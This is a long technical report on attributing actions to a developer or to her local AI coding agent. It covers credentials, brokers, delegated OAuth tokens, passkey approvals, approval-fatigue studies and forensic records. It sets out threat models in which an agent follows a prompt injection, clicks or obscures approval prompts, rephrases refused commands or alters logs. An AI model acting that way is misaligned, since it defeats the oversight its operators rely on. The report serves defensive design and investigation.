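| Code signature | Which program is calling, and that nobody has altered it | By running the same program |
| Process ancestry | Which processes started the program | By starting it through a scheduler, or from a script that Ana runs later |
| Session key | That the caller has a certain key | By reading Ana's key, if they share an account |
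| Separate account | Which account the program runs under | By getting Ana to run its code, or by gaining administrator rights |

Checking code signatures helps keep out unknown software. If the broker accepts only the company's signed database client, a malicious script can't connect to the broker directly. But Ana and her agent both use that client, and the script could run it too.

Process ancestry is more informative, because the broker can follow parent processes upwards and look for the harness. But it can fail even without an attack, because Linux gives a process a new parent if its original parent ends first, and the link to the harness may then disappear. Ancestry is good enough for a warning or a log entry, but not for deciding who may delete a table.

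With separate accounts, the kernel reports user ID 1001 for the agent and 1000 for Ana. The broker also needs its own account. If the broker and the agent both ran under Ana's account, the agent could read the broker's files or change its rules. CapSeal assumes that no attacker has administrator rights and that the operating system isolates processes from each other. The isolation assumption is doubtful when the processes share an account.

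Companies that run many programs on servers can issue each program an identity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard for such identities, and notes that HashiCorp's secret store, Vault, now accepts them directly. An agent with a SPIFFE identity can get a secret from Vault without a separate password. This would not solve the problem on Ana's laptop, because whatever issued the identity would first have to distinguish her processes from the agent's.

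If Ana doesn't want a second account, the broker can apply the agent's narrower rules to everything that runs under her account. It can then require something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a hardware key, before allowing a deletion.

### The name in the remote log

If a broker logs in with Ana's credential, the remote service logs her name, no matter who made the request. The broker has to use a different credential for the log to show a different name.

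Helix can push to GitHub with either the login of the person who approved the work or a GitHub App, an identity that GitHub provides for software. The commit and pull request appear under the name of whichever one it uses. HelixML calls the choice "mostly taste," since an app's name shows that a machine did the work, while a person's name makes someone accountable for it.

If Helix uses the approver's login, an investigator may not be able to tell from GitHub's log which pushes the agent made and which the approver made by hand. Only Helix's own records connect a push to a session and its key, so those records have to be complete and safe from tampering. CapSeal links its entries cryptographically so that later changes are detectable, but this doesn't help if the broker identified the wrong caller.

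### Ana's database password

Suppose Ana's agent now runs under the account `agent`, and the company installs a database broker under a third account. The company changes the production password, because old copies may exist, and gives the new one only to the broker. The agent's database client connects to the broker, which logs in to the production database and passes commands along. Replacing a placeholder in transit often wouldn't work here, because with many databases the client uses the password to answer a challenge, as with an SSH key, and never sends the password itself.

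The broker could enforce a rule that the agent may read data but not delete it by inspecting each command, but it is hard to recognize every deletion from a command's text. In PostgreSQL, a command that looks like a query can contain a deletion or call a stored function that performs one. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which reports how a command runs, also executes that command. hoop.dev, a vendor, describes a gateway that inspects commands and can hold deletions for a person's approval, hide sensitive fields in replies and record the session.

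It is safer for the database to enforce the rule. The company creates a database account called `ana_agent` that can only read tables, and gives the broker that account's password instead of Ana's. The table shows what would happen at 02:14 under each arrangement.

| What the broker has | What happens to the deletion | Name that the database sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's password and no rule | It succeeds | Ana |
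| Ana's password and a rule against deletions | The broker refuses it, if it recognizes the command | None for a refused command, Ana for the rest |
| The password for `ana_agent` | The database refuses it | `ana_agent` |

With `ana_agent`, the test fails and the table survives. The database can log the refused command under a name that Ana doesn't use for her own work, and the broker's record shows the command came from user 1001. Most of the benefit comes from the new database account, which would protect the table even if the agent had the password. The broker adds its own record and keeps the agent from copying the password to another machine, where it could read customer data unobserved.

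The read-only account also blocks legitimate changes, such as correcting a customer's email address. To allow that correction, the broker could offer a single operation that takes a customer number and a new email address and changes one row. The operation would use another database account with permission to update only the email column. The agent could still change the wrong customer's address, but it couldn't delete the table.

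The agent can read everything that `ana_agent` can, and whatever it reads goes to the model's provider. The company should therefore not give `ana_agent` access to tables and columns that the agent doesn't need, such as payment details.

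## Access tokens that name both the agent and the person

The database account `ana_agent` identifies Ana's agent because the company created it for that agent alone. This works for one developer and one database. With 40 developers who each use three agents on five systems, the company would need up to 600 such accounts, each with its own password. It could instead create one account for all agents, but then the log wouldn't show whose agent sent a command.

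An access token is a credential that a login server issues for use with particular services, usually for a limited time. It can name both the agent making a request and the person the agent is acting for. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, recommends a similar arrangement in which agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

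### Three ways to give an agent access

A company can let an agent use its operator's token, give it a service account, or issue it a delegated token.

An agent that uses its operator's token is impersonating the operator, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the term in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). An impersonator has the other party's rights within some defined context, and the receiving service can't tell the two apart. Ana's agent impersonates her whenever it uses her GitHub token, even if she told it to.

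Service accounts belong to programs rather than people, and companies have long used them for jobs such as nightly backups. Culea writes that an agent which logs its actions under a shared service account "has failed delegation outright", because the record doesn't identify the human. That is right for an agent working for Ana, but a service account is reasonable for an agent that updates packages for the whole team every night, because that agent acts for nobody in particular.

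With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the access token shows the receiving service that the agent is acting for Ana. The table shows what a log could contain after the deletion at 02:14.

| What the agent uses | Log entry | What the log leaves open | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's token | Ana deleted the table | Whether it was Ana, her agent or an intruder | Ana's |
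| Shared service account | `coding-agent` deleted the table | Which of 40 developers' agents it was | The account's, which have to cover every developer's tasks |
| Delegated token | `coding-agent-17` deleted the table for Ana | Whether Ana asked for it | Those that the login server put into the token |

The shared account can also give an agent access that its user doesn't have. If one developer's agent needs customer records, every agent using the account can read them, including the agent of an intern who isn't allowed to see them herself.

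The delegated token gives the fullest record, but only if the service writes both names to its log. A service that reads only the token's main name will log Ana alone, as if the agent had used her own token.

### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 extends OAuth, the standard for giving programs limited access, to let programs exchange existing tokens for a new one issued by the authorization server.

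Suppose Ana's company puts a web service, the orders service, in front of its production database, so that agents no longer log in to the database directly. Ana asks her agent to find out why the total on one order is wrong. The exchange works as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the authorization server, which issues a token that represents her. In the exchange, this is the `subject_token`.
2. The agent obtains a token that represents itself, the `actor_token`.
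3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also names the orders service as the destination and lists the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` field that identifies a party allowed to act for her.
5. If the request passes, the server issues a new token, usually with an expiry time.
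6. The agent sends the new token to the orders service with its request. The service checks the token, answers the request and logs both names.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://orders.example.com",
  "exp": 1791332100,
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` identifies the service that should accept it, and `exp` gives the token's expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `sub` (subject) field names Ana, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent. Authorization servers typically sign such tokens, so the agent can't edit the names the way anyone can edit the author line of a Git commit.

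Much of this is optional. If the agent's software sends only Ana's token, the new token names only her and can't record the delegation. Even when the software also sends the agent's token, the authorization server may issue a token with only one name. A customer therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim to support token exchange whether agents will appear in the logs.

The server should also check which program is requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

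The standard also lets a token record that one agent has passed work to another. If agent 17 hands part of the job to a test-running agent, the next token can name the test runner in `act` and put agent 17 in a second `act` field inside the first. The inner names serve only as a history. The orders service must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, so it can't use agent 17's permissions to justify granting a request. Surapani and colleagues describe how chains go wrong without such a record. Each agent passes on a summary of the task, and the last one may call a service with a credential that identifies its software but no longer identifies the user.

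If the company cancels Ana's sign-in token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. This is because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one.

### When the token allows more than the task needs

RFC 8693 suggests limiting the scope of a delegated token but doesn't require it. In its example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the user's.

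Suppose Ana's sign-in token lets her read, update and delete orders. Her agent only has to read one order, but a careless test makes it send a command to delete them all. Whether the command succeeds depends on the scope that the authorization server put into the agent's token.

| Scope of the agent's token | What happens to the deletion | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read, update and delete | It succeeds | Everything Ana can do to orders |
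| Read and update | The service refuses it | Overwrite every order with wrong values |
| Read | The service refuses it | Read every order |

All three tokens name Ana and the agent correctly. With the first, the company would know who deleted its orders but would still have to restore them from a backup. With the second, the agent could do nearly as much damage by other means.

Culea wants to make narrowing mandatory for local agents, so that the token's scope is always a strict subset of the person's own. This guarantees that the agent can never do more than Ana, but it might still be able to do almost as much. Her company could satisfy the rule by withholding only the permission to print invoices from the agent, so it still has to decide which permissions each task needs. The rule also fails for someone with a single permission, because the agent would get none.

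A request that covers several services requires particular care, because each scope in it applies to each service. If S is the set of scopes and T the set of services, the request asks for every pair in S × T. Suppose the agent has to delete test orders in staging and read real ones in production, and its software asks for both in one request:

- S = {read, delete}
- T = {staging, production}
- S × T contains 2 × 2 = 4 permissions, including deletion in production.

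Two separate requests avoid this. One is for read and delete access in staging, and the other is for read access in production. Together they cover the three permissions the agent needs.

Scopes are also crude. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as `email.send` specifies neither the recipient nor the purpose. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more detailed permissions, which for Ana's agent could be limited to a single order number. But Ana gave the agent its task in ordinary English, and a person or program has to translate her sentence into permissions before the server can enforce them. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

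### 1Password's design for agents on a laptop

Step 2 of the exchange is the difficult one on a workstation. A cloud platform can confirm the identity of the programs it hosts because it starts them. On a laptop, the operator's other programs might read any key the agent uses to identify itself.

Culea's article from July 2026 proposes a solution for this case. It comes from a vendor, and the design depends on a trusted application of the kind that 1Password sells. Culea calls it a reference architecture, built from existing and emerging standards, and describes it as aspirational, with no claim that 1Password or anyone else has shipped all of it. It would work roughly as follows:

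1. When the operator installs the trusted application, it uses a key pair in the computer's secure hardware, which never releases the private key. The application registers the public key with the authorization server. The server applies stricter rules to computers that the company doesn't manage.
2. When an agent requests an identity, the application checks the agent's code signature through the operating system. The signature shows who published the program, and the publisher's name becomes part of the agent's identifier.
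3. If the check succeeds, the application signs an identity token that lasts ten minutes or less and gives it to the agent. The agent never has a long-lived key.
4. The operator signs in with a method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key.
5. The agent exchanges the operator's token and its own identity token for an access token, with the operator in `sub` and the agent in `act`. This one lasts about a quarter of an hour.
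6. Before each call to a tool, the agent requests a transaction token, which lasts about 60 seconds and covers one tool and one declared purpose. The receiving service checks it together with the access token.

A separate broker attaches the tokens to requests, so the model never receives them. Each log entry contains the identifiers of the access token and the transaction, so an investigator can trace a single action to a task, an agent and a person.

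The short token lifetimes could have prevented the deletion. Suppose Ana signs in at 23:40 and her token lasts an hour. The agent can keep trading it for new access tokens until 00:40, and the last of those expires at about 00:55. The agent can't renew its access without her after that, because Culea's design gives local agents no refresh tokens. At 02:14 it has no valid token for production, so the deletion fails. A legitimate overnight task that needed production data would also fail. The design relies on a person being at the keyboard, so it is poorly suited to long unattended jobs.

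### Weak points in the design

An intruder who can start the genuine agent with his own instructions will pass the code-signature check. If the harness is a script, the operating system may report the signature of its interpreter, such as Python, which would be the same for any other Python script. Culea describes the check for macOS and Windows. On Ana's Linux laptop, where programs usually carry no such signature, a separate account for the agent would be a more practical way to recognize it.

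Culea admits that other processes under the same account can still read tokens in memory while they are valid. A malicious program could copy the agent's tokens and make requests with them, and the log would then name Ana and her agent even though neither made the requests. Investigators might trust that record more than an older kind of log because it looks so specific.

NIST mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession as a possible remedy. This standard ties a token to a private key, so a thief with only the token can't use it. But if the agent keeps the key in its own memory, the malicious program that steals the token can copy the key too. The key would have to stay in secure hardware or with a program running under another account, and the thief would also have to be unable to request signatures made with it.

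In Culea's diagram, the local agent receives Ana's own sign-in token, which it needs for the exchange. This leaves another gap if the orders service also accepts that token directly, because the agent could then skip the exchange and appear as Ana. The example in RFC 8693 avoids this by addressing the user's token only to the authorization server, and Ana's company should do the same. The company also has to remove her older credentials from the agent's reach.

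The transaction tokens are meant to limit prompt injection. In Culea's example, a developer asks an agent to open a pull request, and a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to delete a branch and push to production. The service refuses, because nobody issued a transaction token for those actions.

This is less certain than it sounds because, in the diagram, the agent itself records the declared purpose and requests the token. An agent that has followed the hidden instruction could declare the deletion as its purpose. The authorization server would then have to refuse on other grounds. In the example it could, because the access token covers only opening a pull request in one repository, so much of the protection comes from the token's narrow scope. Culea concedes that a match with the declared purpose doesn't prove that an action serves what the user wanted.

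1Password has released part of the design in 1Password for Claude, which works with Claude on the user's machine. The product checks the connecting application's code signature, asks the person to approve each request, gives short-lived access and logs each grant. It doesn't yet have the standard agent identifiers, the token exchange that names both the agent and the person, or the transaction tokens. The approvals and the log are useful on their own, but without the token exchange, a website that Claude logs in to this way presumably still receives the person's login and records only the person's name.

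### GitHub's identity for Copilot

GitHub already records both the agent and the person when its own agent, Copilot, runs in the cloud. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is the author of each commit it makes and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Each commit message also contains a permanent link to the session logs, so a reviewer can look up why Copilot made a change.

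Copilot now signs its commits too, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. A missing "Verified" badge is now a good reason to suspect that a Copilot commit is fake, though it proved little when safnet faked one. Projects that require signed commits can also use the agent without turning off that rule.

The audit log for companies goes further than the commit. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists these fields:

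| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did, such as creating a pull request |
| `actor_is_agent` | Always true for an agent's actions |
| `user` | The person who initiated the action |
| `agent_session_id` | The session that produced the action, if there was one |

A company's administrators can filter the log for Copilot's activity over the past 180 days. The `user` and `actor_is_agent` fields serve much the same purpose as `sub` and `act` in a delegated token. If Copilot deletes a branch, the company can find out who started the task and which session to read.

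GitHub can fill in these fields because a logged-in user gives the task to an agent that GitHub operates. If a program on Ana's laptop pushes commits with her SSH key, GitHub can't tell whether an agent is pushing them, so it has no grounds to set `actor_is_agent`.

### Which identities cover a laptop

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also provide identities for software that runs in their clouds. A program on one of their machines can get short-lived credentials from the platform, which has a record of what it started and for which customer. All three have extended this to AI agents, Microsoft through its identity service, Entra. These identities work best for agents that the provider hosts. A developer can put a key for a cloud service account on her laptop, but that adds another secret stored in a file.

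| Identity | Where the agent runs | What the records can show | Does it cover an agent on a laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's for Copilot | GitHub's cloud | Copilot and the person who started the task | No |
| Cloud providers' agent identities | Mainly the provider's platform | The agent, and the person if the system uses delegation | Only if someone supplies a credential or another way to vouch for it |
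| Windows session containers | A Windows computer | The agent's own identity on that computer | Yes, but remote services may still see the person's login |
| 1Password for Claude | The user's computer | Each grant, in 1Password's log | Yes, but without a token that names both |

Microsoft has promised Entra support for its Windows containers. If that support works as described, it would cover the case that GitHub's fields leave out, at least for agents that run inside a container.

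Ana's company can run its own authorization server without waiting for any of these, give the agent a separate Linux account, and have a broker under a third account obtain the delegated tokens. The orders service can then log both names. This is more work than buying a product, and it helps only with services that accept such tokens. GitHub, for example, decides for itself which credentials it accepts and what it records.

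### Work on standards

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February, and NIST invited comments on it until April 2. The paper outlines a possible project and sets no rules. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk summary by Galluzzo (2026).

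NIST has since released an overview of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. It hasn't settled what the project will produce, according to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One option is a working demonstration, which could show companies how to fit the existing standards together.

In the post *Back to the Future*, which draws on these comments, NIST warns that an agent with its user's local account can impersonate her, which makes it harder to prove later who did something. Local agents also make it harder for a company to keep a central register of agents, and they lead people to store permanent credentials in files. NIST still expects local agents to persist, and suggests a hardened harness or a tightly controlled sandbox.

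The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity company Okta, wrote a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. It treats an agent like any other running program, which needs a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. When an agent acts for a user, the audit trail should record that user too. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials and advises against using permanent API keys to identify agents.

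An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which is still some way from being an agreed standard.

Other drafts deal with narrower gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the `act` field is a useful building block but that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use it across token types or to classify the actor. A service might therefore learn that `coding-agent-17` is acting for Ana but not whether it is an AI agent or an ordinary script. The draft is an individual's proposal, and its April version was set to expire on November 1, 2026.

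*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), whose author works at Anthropic, proposes a method for platforms that host many agents. The platform gives each agent an identifier, which it never reuses, and signs a statement that the agent can exchange for access tokens. Ana's laptop has no such platform to sign a statement for her agent, so this proposal would help more with cloud sessions than local ones.

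### How widely companies use delegation

The available evidence suggests that tokens naming both the agent and the person are still uncommon. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, looking for systems in which a person can trace an agent's action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably support all three from end to end. Their review covers published systems and doesn't measure how many companies use delegated tokens. Tokens with both names extend OAuth, and few of the MCP tool servers in Skverer's count used OAuth at all.

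NIST reports that people commonly share their personal and work credentials with agents. They do this largely for convenience. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", which can use tools but aren't registered with the company. Such an agent often works with a shared key or its operator's login, so the services it contacts can't attribute its actions. The review warns that burdensome rules make people hide their agents.

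A company that wants both names in its logs has to make the delegated token easy to get. If Ana has to fill in a form and wait two days for one, she can instead paste her own token into the agent's settings in ten seconds, and the logs will still show only her name.

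## Proving that a person was present

When Ana's agent borrows her login, nothing in the request marks it as the agent's. Her company can instead have the service refuse a few actions, such as deleting a production table, unless the request includes proof that a human took part. The same rule applies to Ana, her agent and an intruder, so the service doesn't need to work out which of them sent the request. Culea considers the person at the keyboard the strongest protection available on a laptop.

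### Passkeys and hardware-backed keys

A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password for one website. The site stores the public key, and an authenticator holds the private key. The authenticator can be a phone, a small USB device or part of the laptop. The standard for passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the body that publishes web standards. A login works roughly as follows:

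1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a random value that it uses only once.
2. The browser puts the challenge and the site's address into a short record, the client data. It sends the authenticator a hash of this record, which is a fixed-length value that changes if the record does.
3. The authenticator waits for a touch and, if the site requires it, a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The authenticator signs, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

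The signature covers two pieces of data joined together:

```
signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data + SHA-256(client data))
```

The authenticator data is at least 37 bytes long. It contains a 32-byte hash of the site's name, one byte of flags and a 4-byte counter. In devices that use the counter, it rises with every signature, so a value that doesn't rise may mean someone has cloned the device. The "user present" flag records a touch, and the "user verified" flag records a successful PIN or fingerprint check.

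SSH keys can use the same hardware. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* manual, the key file on the laptop then contains only a handle, which is useless without the device. The device signs the flags, the counter, and hashes of an application name and the message, according to OpenSSH's documentation. In a login, the message identifies the connection and the account.

Ana could create an SSH key that needs no touch, but servers refuse its signatures by default. She can also require a PIN for each signature. Some devices enforce the PIN themselves, as Weisgerber explains in *verify-required* (2025), so software on the laptop can't skip it.

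### What a touch proves

If the device works properly, a signature with the "user present" flag proves that someone touched this device for this challenge. It doesn't prove that the person was Ana. A PIN or fingerprint narrows down who it was, but W3C points out that several people may know the same PIN or register their fingerprints on one device.

The touch also doesn't prove the person started the request. Suppose Ana types `git push` just as her agent opens a connection to the production server. Her key blinks twice and she touches it twice, assuming the first attempt failed. Both signatures are valid, and one lets the agent into production.

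Proof that a person was present doesn't show that they understood the request. W3C defines user consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, but a USB key with only a light can't display a prompt.

The flag is also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets it. W3C allows an authenticator to be ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, and a malicious authenticator could set the flag without anyone touching it. When Ana registers her key, a service can guard against this by requiring an attestation, which is signed evidence of what kind of authenticator she has.

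### Approving one specific deletion

Because a touch at login doesn't cover the session that follows, Ana's company could have its database broker ask for approval of each deletion instead. Suppose the table is called `customers`:

1. Someone sends the command to delete `customers`. The broker writes down the command, the database, the time and a random value, and computes a hash of this record.
2. The broker sends the record to an approval page on Ana's phone, which displays the action and computes the same hash.
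3. Ana approves with her fingerprint, and her passkey signs with the hash as the challenge.
4. The broker checks the signature, compares the hash with the record of the command it is about to run, and runs that command once.

If the agent changes `customers` to `orders` after she approves, the hashes no longer match and the broker refuses. The random value stops anyone from reusing the approval. The table compares this with two weaker approvals.

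| Approval | What Ana sees | What she approves | Could the agent use it to delete the table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch on a USB key at login | A blinking light | One login | Yes, if her account may delete tables |
| Generic prompt on her phone | "Allow access to production?" | Access for a session | Yes, at any time during the session |
| Signature over the action | "Delete table `customers` in production" | That command, once | Only if she approves that deletion |

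Passkeys alone don't provide such a display. *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a presentation by the Swiss security company cnlab, points out that with plain Web Authentication people don't know in detail what they are confirming. Ana therefore has to trust that the approval page shows the action whose hash she signs.

For online payments, W3C's draft standard *Secure Payment Confirmation* produces cryptographic evidence that the buyer confirmed the details of a transaction. It adds explicit fields for the payee, amount, currency and payment method. According to StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, the browser displays these details and the buyer signs them by authenticating. Chrome includes the feature. The standard covers only payments, so Ana's company would have to decide for itself what a deletion request must display.

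### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's November 2026 design combines approvals of this kind with keys for the agent's routine work. The Agent Authenticator is a background program that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. It keeps a separate key in secure hardware for each agent and service, so the agent's key for GitHub is useless anywhere else. It works as follows:

1. Ana signs a mandate with her passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.
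2. The agent requests an action. The harness, rather than the model, supplies the service's address, which it takes from the live connection. A prompt injection therefore can't get a signature for one service by naming another.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If it is routine, the authenticator signs it with the flag `mb`, which means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
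4. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to Ana's phone. Her approval signs a hash of that one request. The authenticator then sets the flag `ha`, which means that a human approved this specific action, and attaches her signature.
5. The service verifies the signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

Suppose Ana's mandate allows the agent to read from production but requires her approval for deletion. At 02:14 her phone would display a request, she would sleep through it, and the deletion would fail. For the few actions that need approval, the `ha` flag shows whether Ana wanted the action, which a delegated token does not show.

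The authenticator also writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request, and chains these records cryptographically, as CapSeal does. Every signature sent to a service includes the hash of the latest record, which gives the service independent evidence of what the chain contained at that time. Someone with administrator rights could stop the program, but this would leave a visible gap. The chain covers actions that use a credential. Other actions, such as edits to local files, can appear in it only as reports from the agent's own harness, and the record labels them that way.

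Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements. The design also assumes that attackers lack administrator rights on the laptop, which is a serious limit where the agent can use `sudo`. An attacker with those rights could defeat the check on which process is asking for a signature. They still couldn't forge an approval from a key on Ana's phone, but they might send the phone a misleading summary. The phone should therefore build its display from the data that Ana signs, not from a description written on the laptop.

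### People who approve everything

An approval is worth little if people give it automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior it measured. When a prompt partway through displayed a clearly dangerous command, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

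Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with people no longer reading familiar prompts.

Many developers themselves say they often approve some of an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they did this for at least one of the seven types of action it asked about, such as running destructive commands. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to commands. It was higher among developers who knew of a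 security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts because of fatigue and time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in code review. Among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code could explain part of this.

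One reply is to require a person's approval for very few actions. Ana might need to approve only deleting production data, publishing her package, creating credentials and changing backups, which could mean a few approvals a month instead of dozens a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

However, fewer prompts may not be enough. Even early in a session, when the testers had seen few prompts, about 83% of them approved the dangerous command. The command appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a rare request on their phone that requires a fingerprint. Ganesan acknowledges that this needs user studies.

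The display matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts display a command rather than its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. A signature over that command would record Ana's approval of something she couldn't judge. A better prompt would show her that the command deletes the table `customers`, how many records it contains and whether she can restore them.

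Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read the plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were also less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

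### Work that continues overnight

Approvals also defeat the purpose of an agent that works while its operator sleeps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away if Claude Code asks before every command and file change. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning.

This is a strong objection to approving every action, but a much weaker one to approving a few. Ana can sign a mandate at 23:40 that covers reading files, running tests and pushing to one branch, and the agent can do all of this without her. If the task requires deleting a production table, the agent can leave the request for the morning. Few deletions are urgent, and the company can send urgent requests to a colleague on duty.

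Waking Ana for each request would be a mistake, because she may approve one just to get back to sleep. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, so hers might rephrase the command and ask again. The company should hold requests overnight and limit how many the agent can send. As with any broker, the approval achieves little while Ana's old password still works.

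### Agents that operate the screen

If Ana approves deletions by clicking a button on her laptop, an agent that controls the mouse can click it for her. Requiring her to touch a USB key prevents this because the agent can't touch it. But if the key has no display, W3C's design leaves the prompts to the computer. A malicious program, or an agent that has followed a prompt injection, could cover the deletion request with a window asking Ana to log in to her email, and she would approve the deletion when she touched the key.

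A phone is safer because it has its own display, but only if the approval has to happen on the phone. Many passkeys sync between devices, so a copy could end up on the laptop. Ganesan recommends passkeys that stay on one device. A service can enforce this by refusing any key whose authenticator data has a flag showing that it allows backups.

Some laptops can also display and control a phone's screen, which could give the agent access to the approval page again. Ana should turn that feature off for the phone she uses for approvals and require her fingerprint each time, since an agent can tap a button on a mirrored screen but can't provide a fingerprint.

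## Telling the agent's acts from the operator's afterwards

Nobody asked Ana for a fingerprint at 02:14, so her company has to use existing records to work out who deleted the table. Some are on her laptop, in files that she and her agent can both edit. Others are held by whoever runs the database, the network or the model. Before relying on any of them, an investigator needs to know who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

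### The available records

| Record | Who writes it | Could Ana or her agent alter it? | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The harness, to a file on the laptop | Yes, both could | Anything that happened outside the agent's tools |
| Harness telemetry | The harness, which sends it to its vendor or to the company | Not once it has left the laptop, but either could turn it off beforehand | Often the text of the command |
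| Operating-system audit log | The kernel and a background program | Only with administrator rights | Prompts, and commands that someone types inside a running program |
| Network logs | The home router or the company's firewall | Ana may control the router, but not the firewall | Which process connected, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Model provider's logs | The provider | No | Anything the harness didn't send to the model |
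| Remote service's log | The service | Only with administrator rights there | Who on the laptop made the request |

The last row is less reassuring in Ana's case because her agent had access to the database administrator's password and might have been able to change the database's own log.

The transcript is usually the most informative record. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw leaves on the disk. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a Linux virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after. In OpenClaw's transcript, each tool call has an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments. A later entry with the same identifier contains the output and, for shell commands, sometimes the duration and whether the command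 succeeded. If Ana's harness works similarly and her agent typed the deletion itself, the transcript should contain both the command and the database's reply.

OpenClaw also writes a runtime log to a temporary folder. Gruber and Hilgert regard a tool call that appears in this log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so restarting the agent two days after an incident may destroy the log needed for this comparison. Deleted sessions are easier to recover because OpenClaw only renames the file.

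Transcripts sometimes include the model's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than the tool calls. Many providers supply only a summary, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which the models' stated reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. Running the task again won't establish who acted either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated actions under the same conditions, they got different traces. For example, OpenClaw could respond to a request for a reminder by creating a scheduled job or by editing a file of standing tasks.

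A copy that leaves the laptop immediately is much harder to tamper with. GitHub now offers this for Copilot to Enterprise Cloud customers that manage their employees' accounts. If an administrator turns it on, GitHub streams prompts, responses and tool calls to the company's log server. The stream covers Copilot's command-line program, code editors and cloud agent. Without it, the company can fetch only the last 48 hours of this data, which is too little if a table disappears early on Saturday and nobody notices until Monday afternoon. GitHub's ordinary audit log goes back much further, but *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf*, a guide from the security vendor Cantina, notes that the log omits prompts users send to Copilot locally.

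### Tracing the deletion back

The investigator should start by copying all the records, including temporary files, without restarting the agent. The procedure is then as follows:

1. **Fix the time of the act.** Compare the database's clock with the laptop's and convert both to the same time zone. If the laptop is 40 seconds slow, a command that it recorded at 02:13:27 could be the deletion that the database recorded at 02:14:07.
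2. **Match the act to a tool call.** Look for a call whose time, text and result fit the database's entry. The call may not mention the table at all. If the agent ran the test suite at 02:14:02, read the tests to see whether one of them deletes it.
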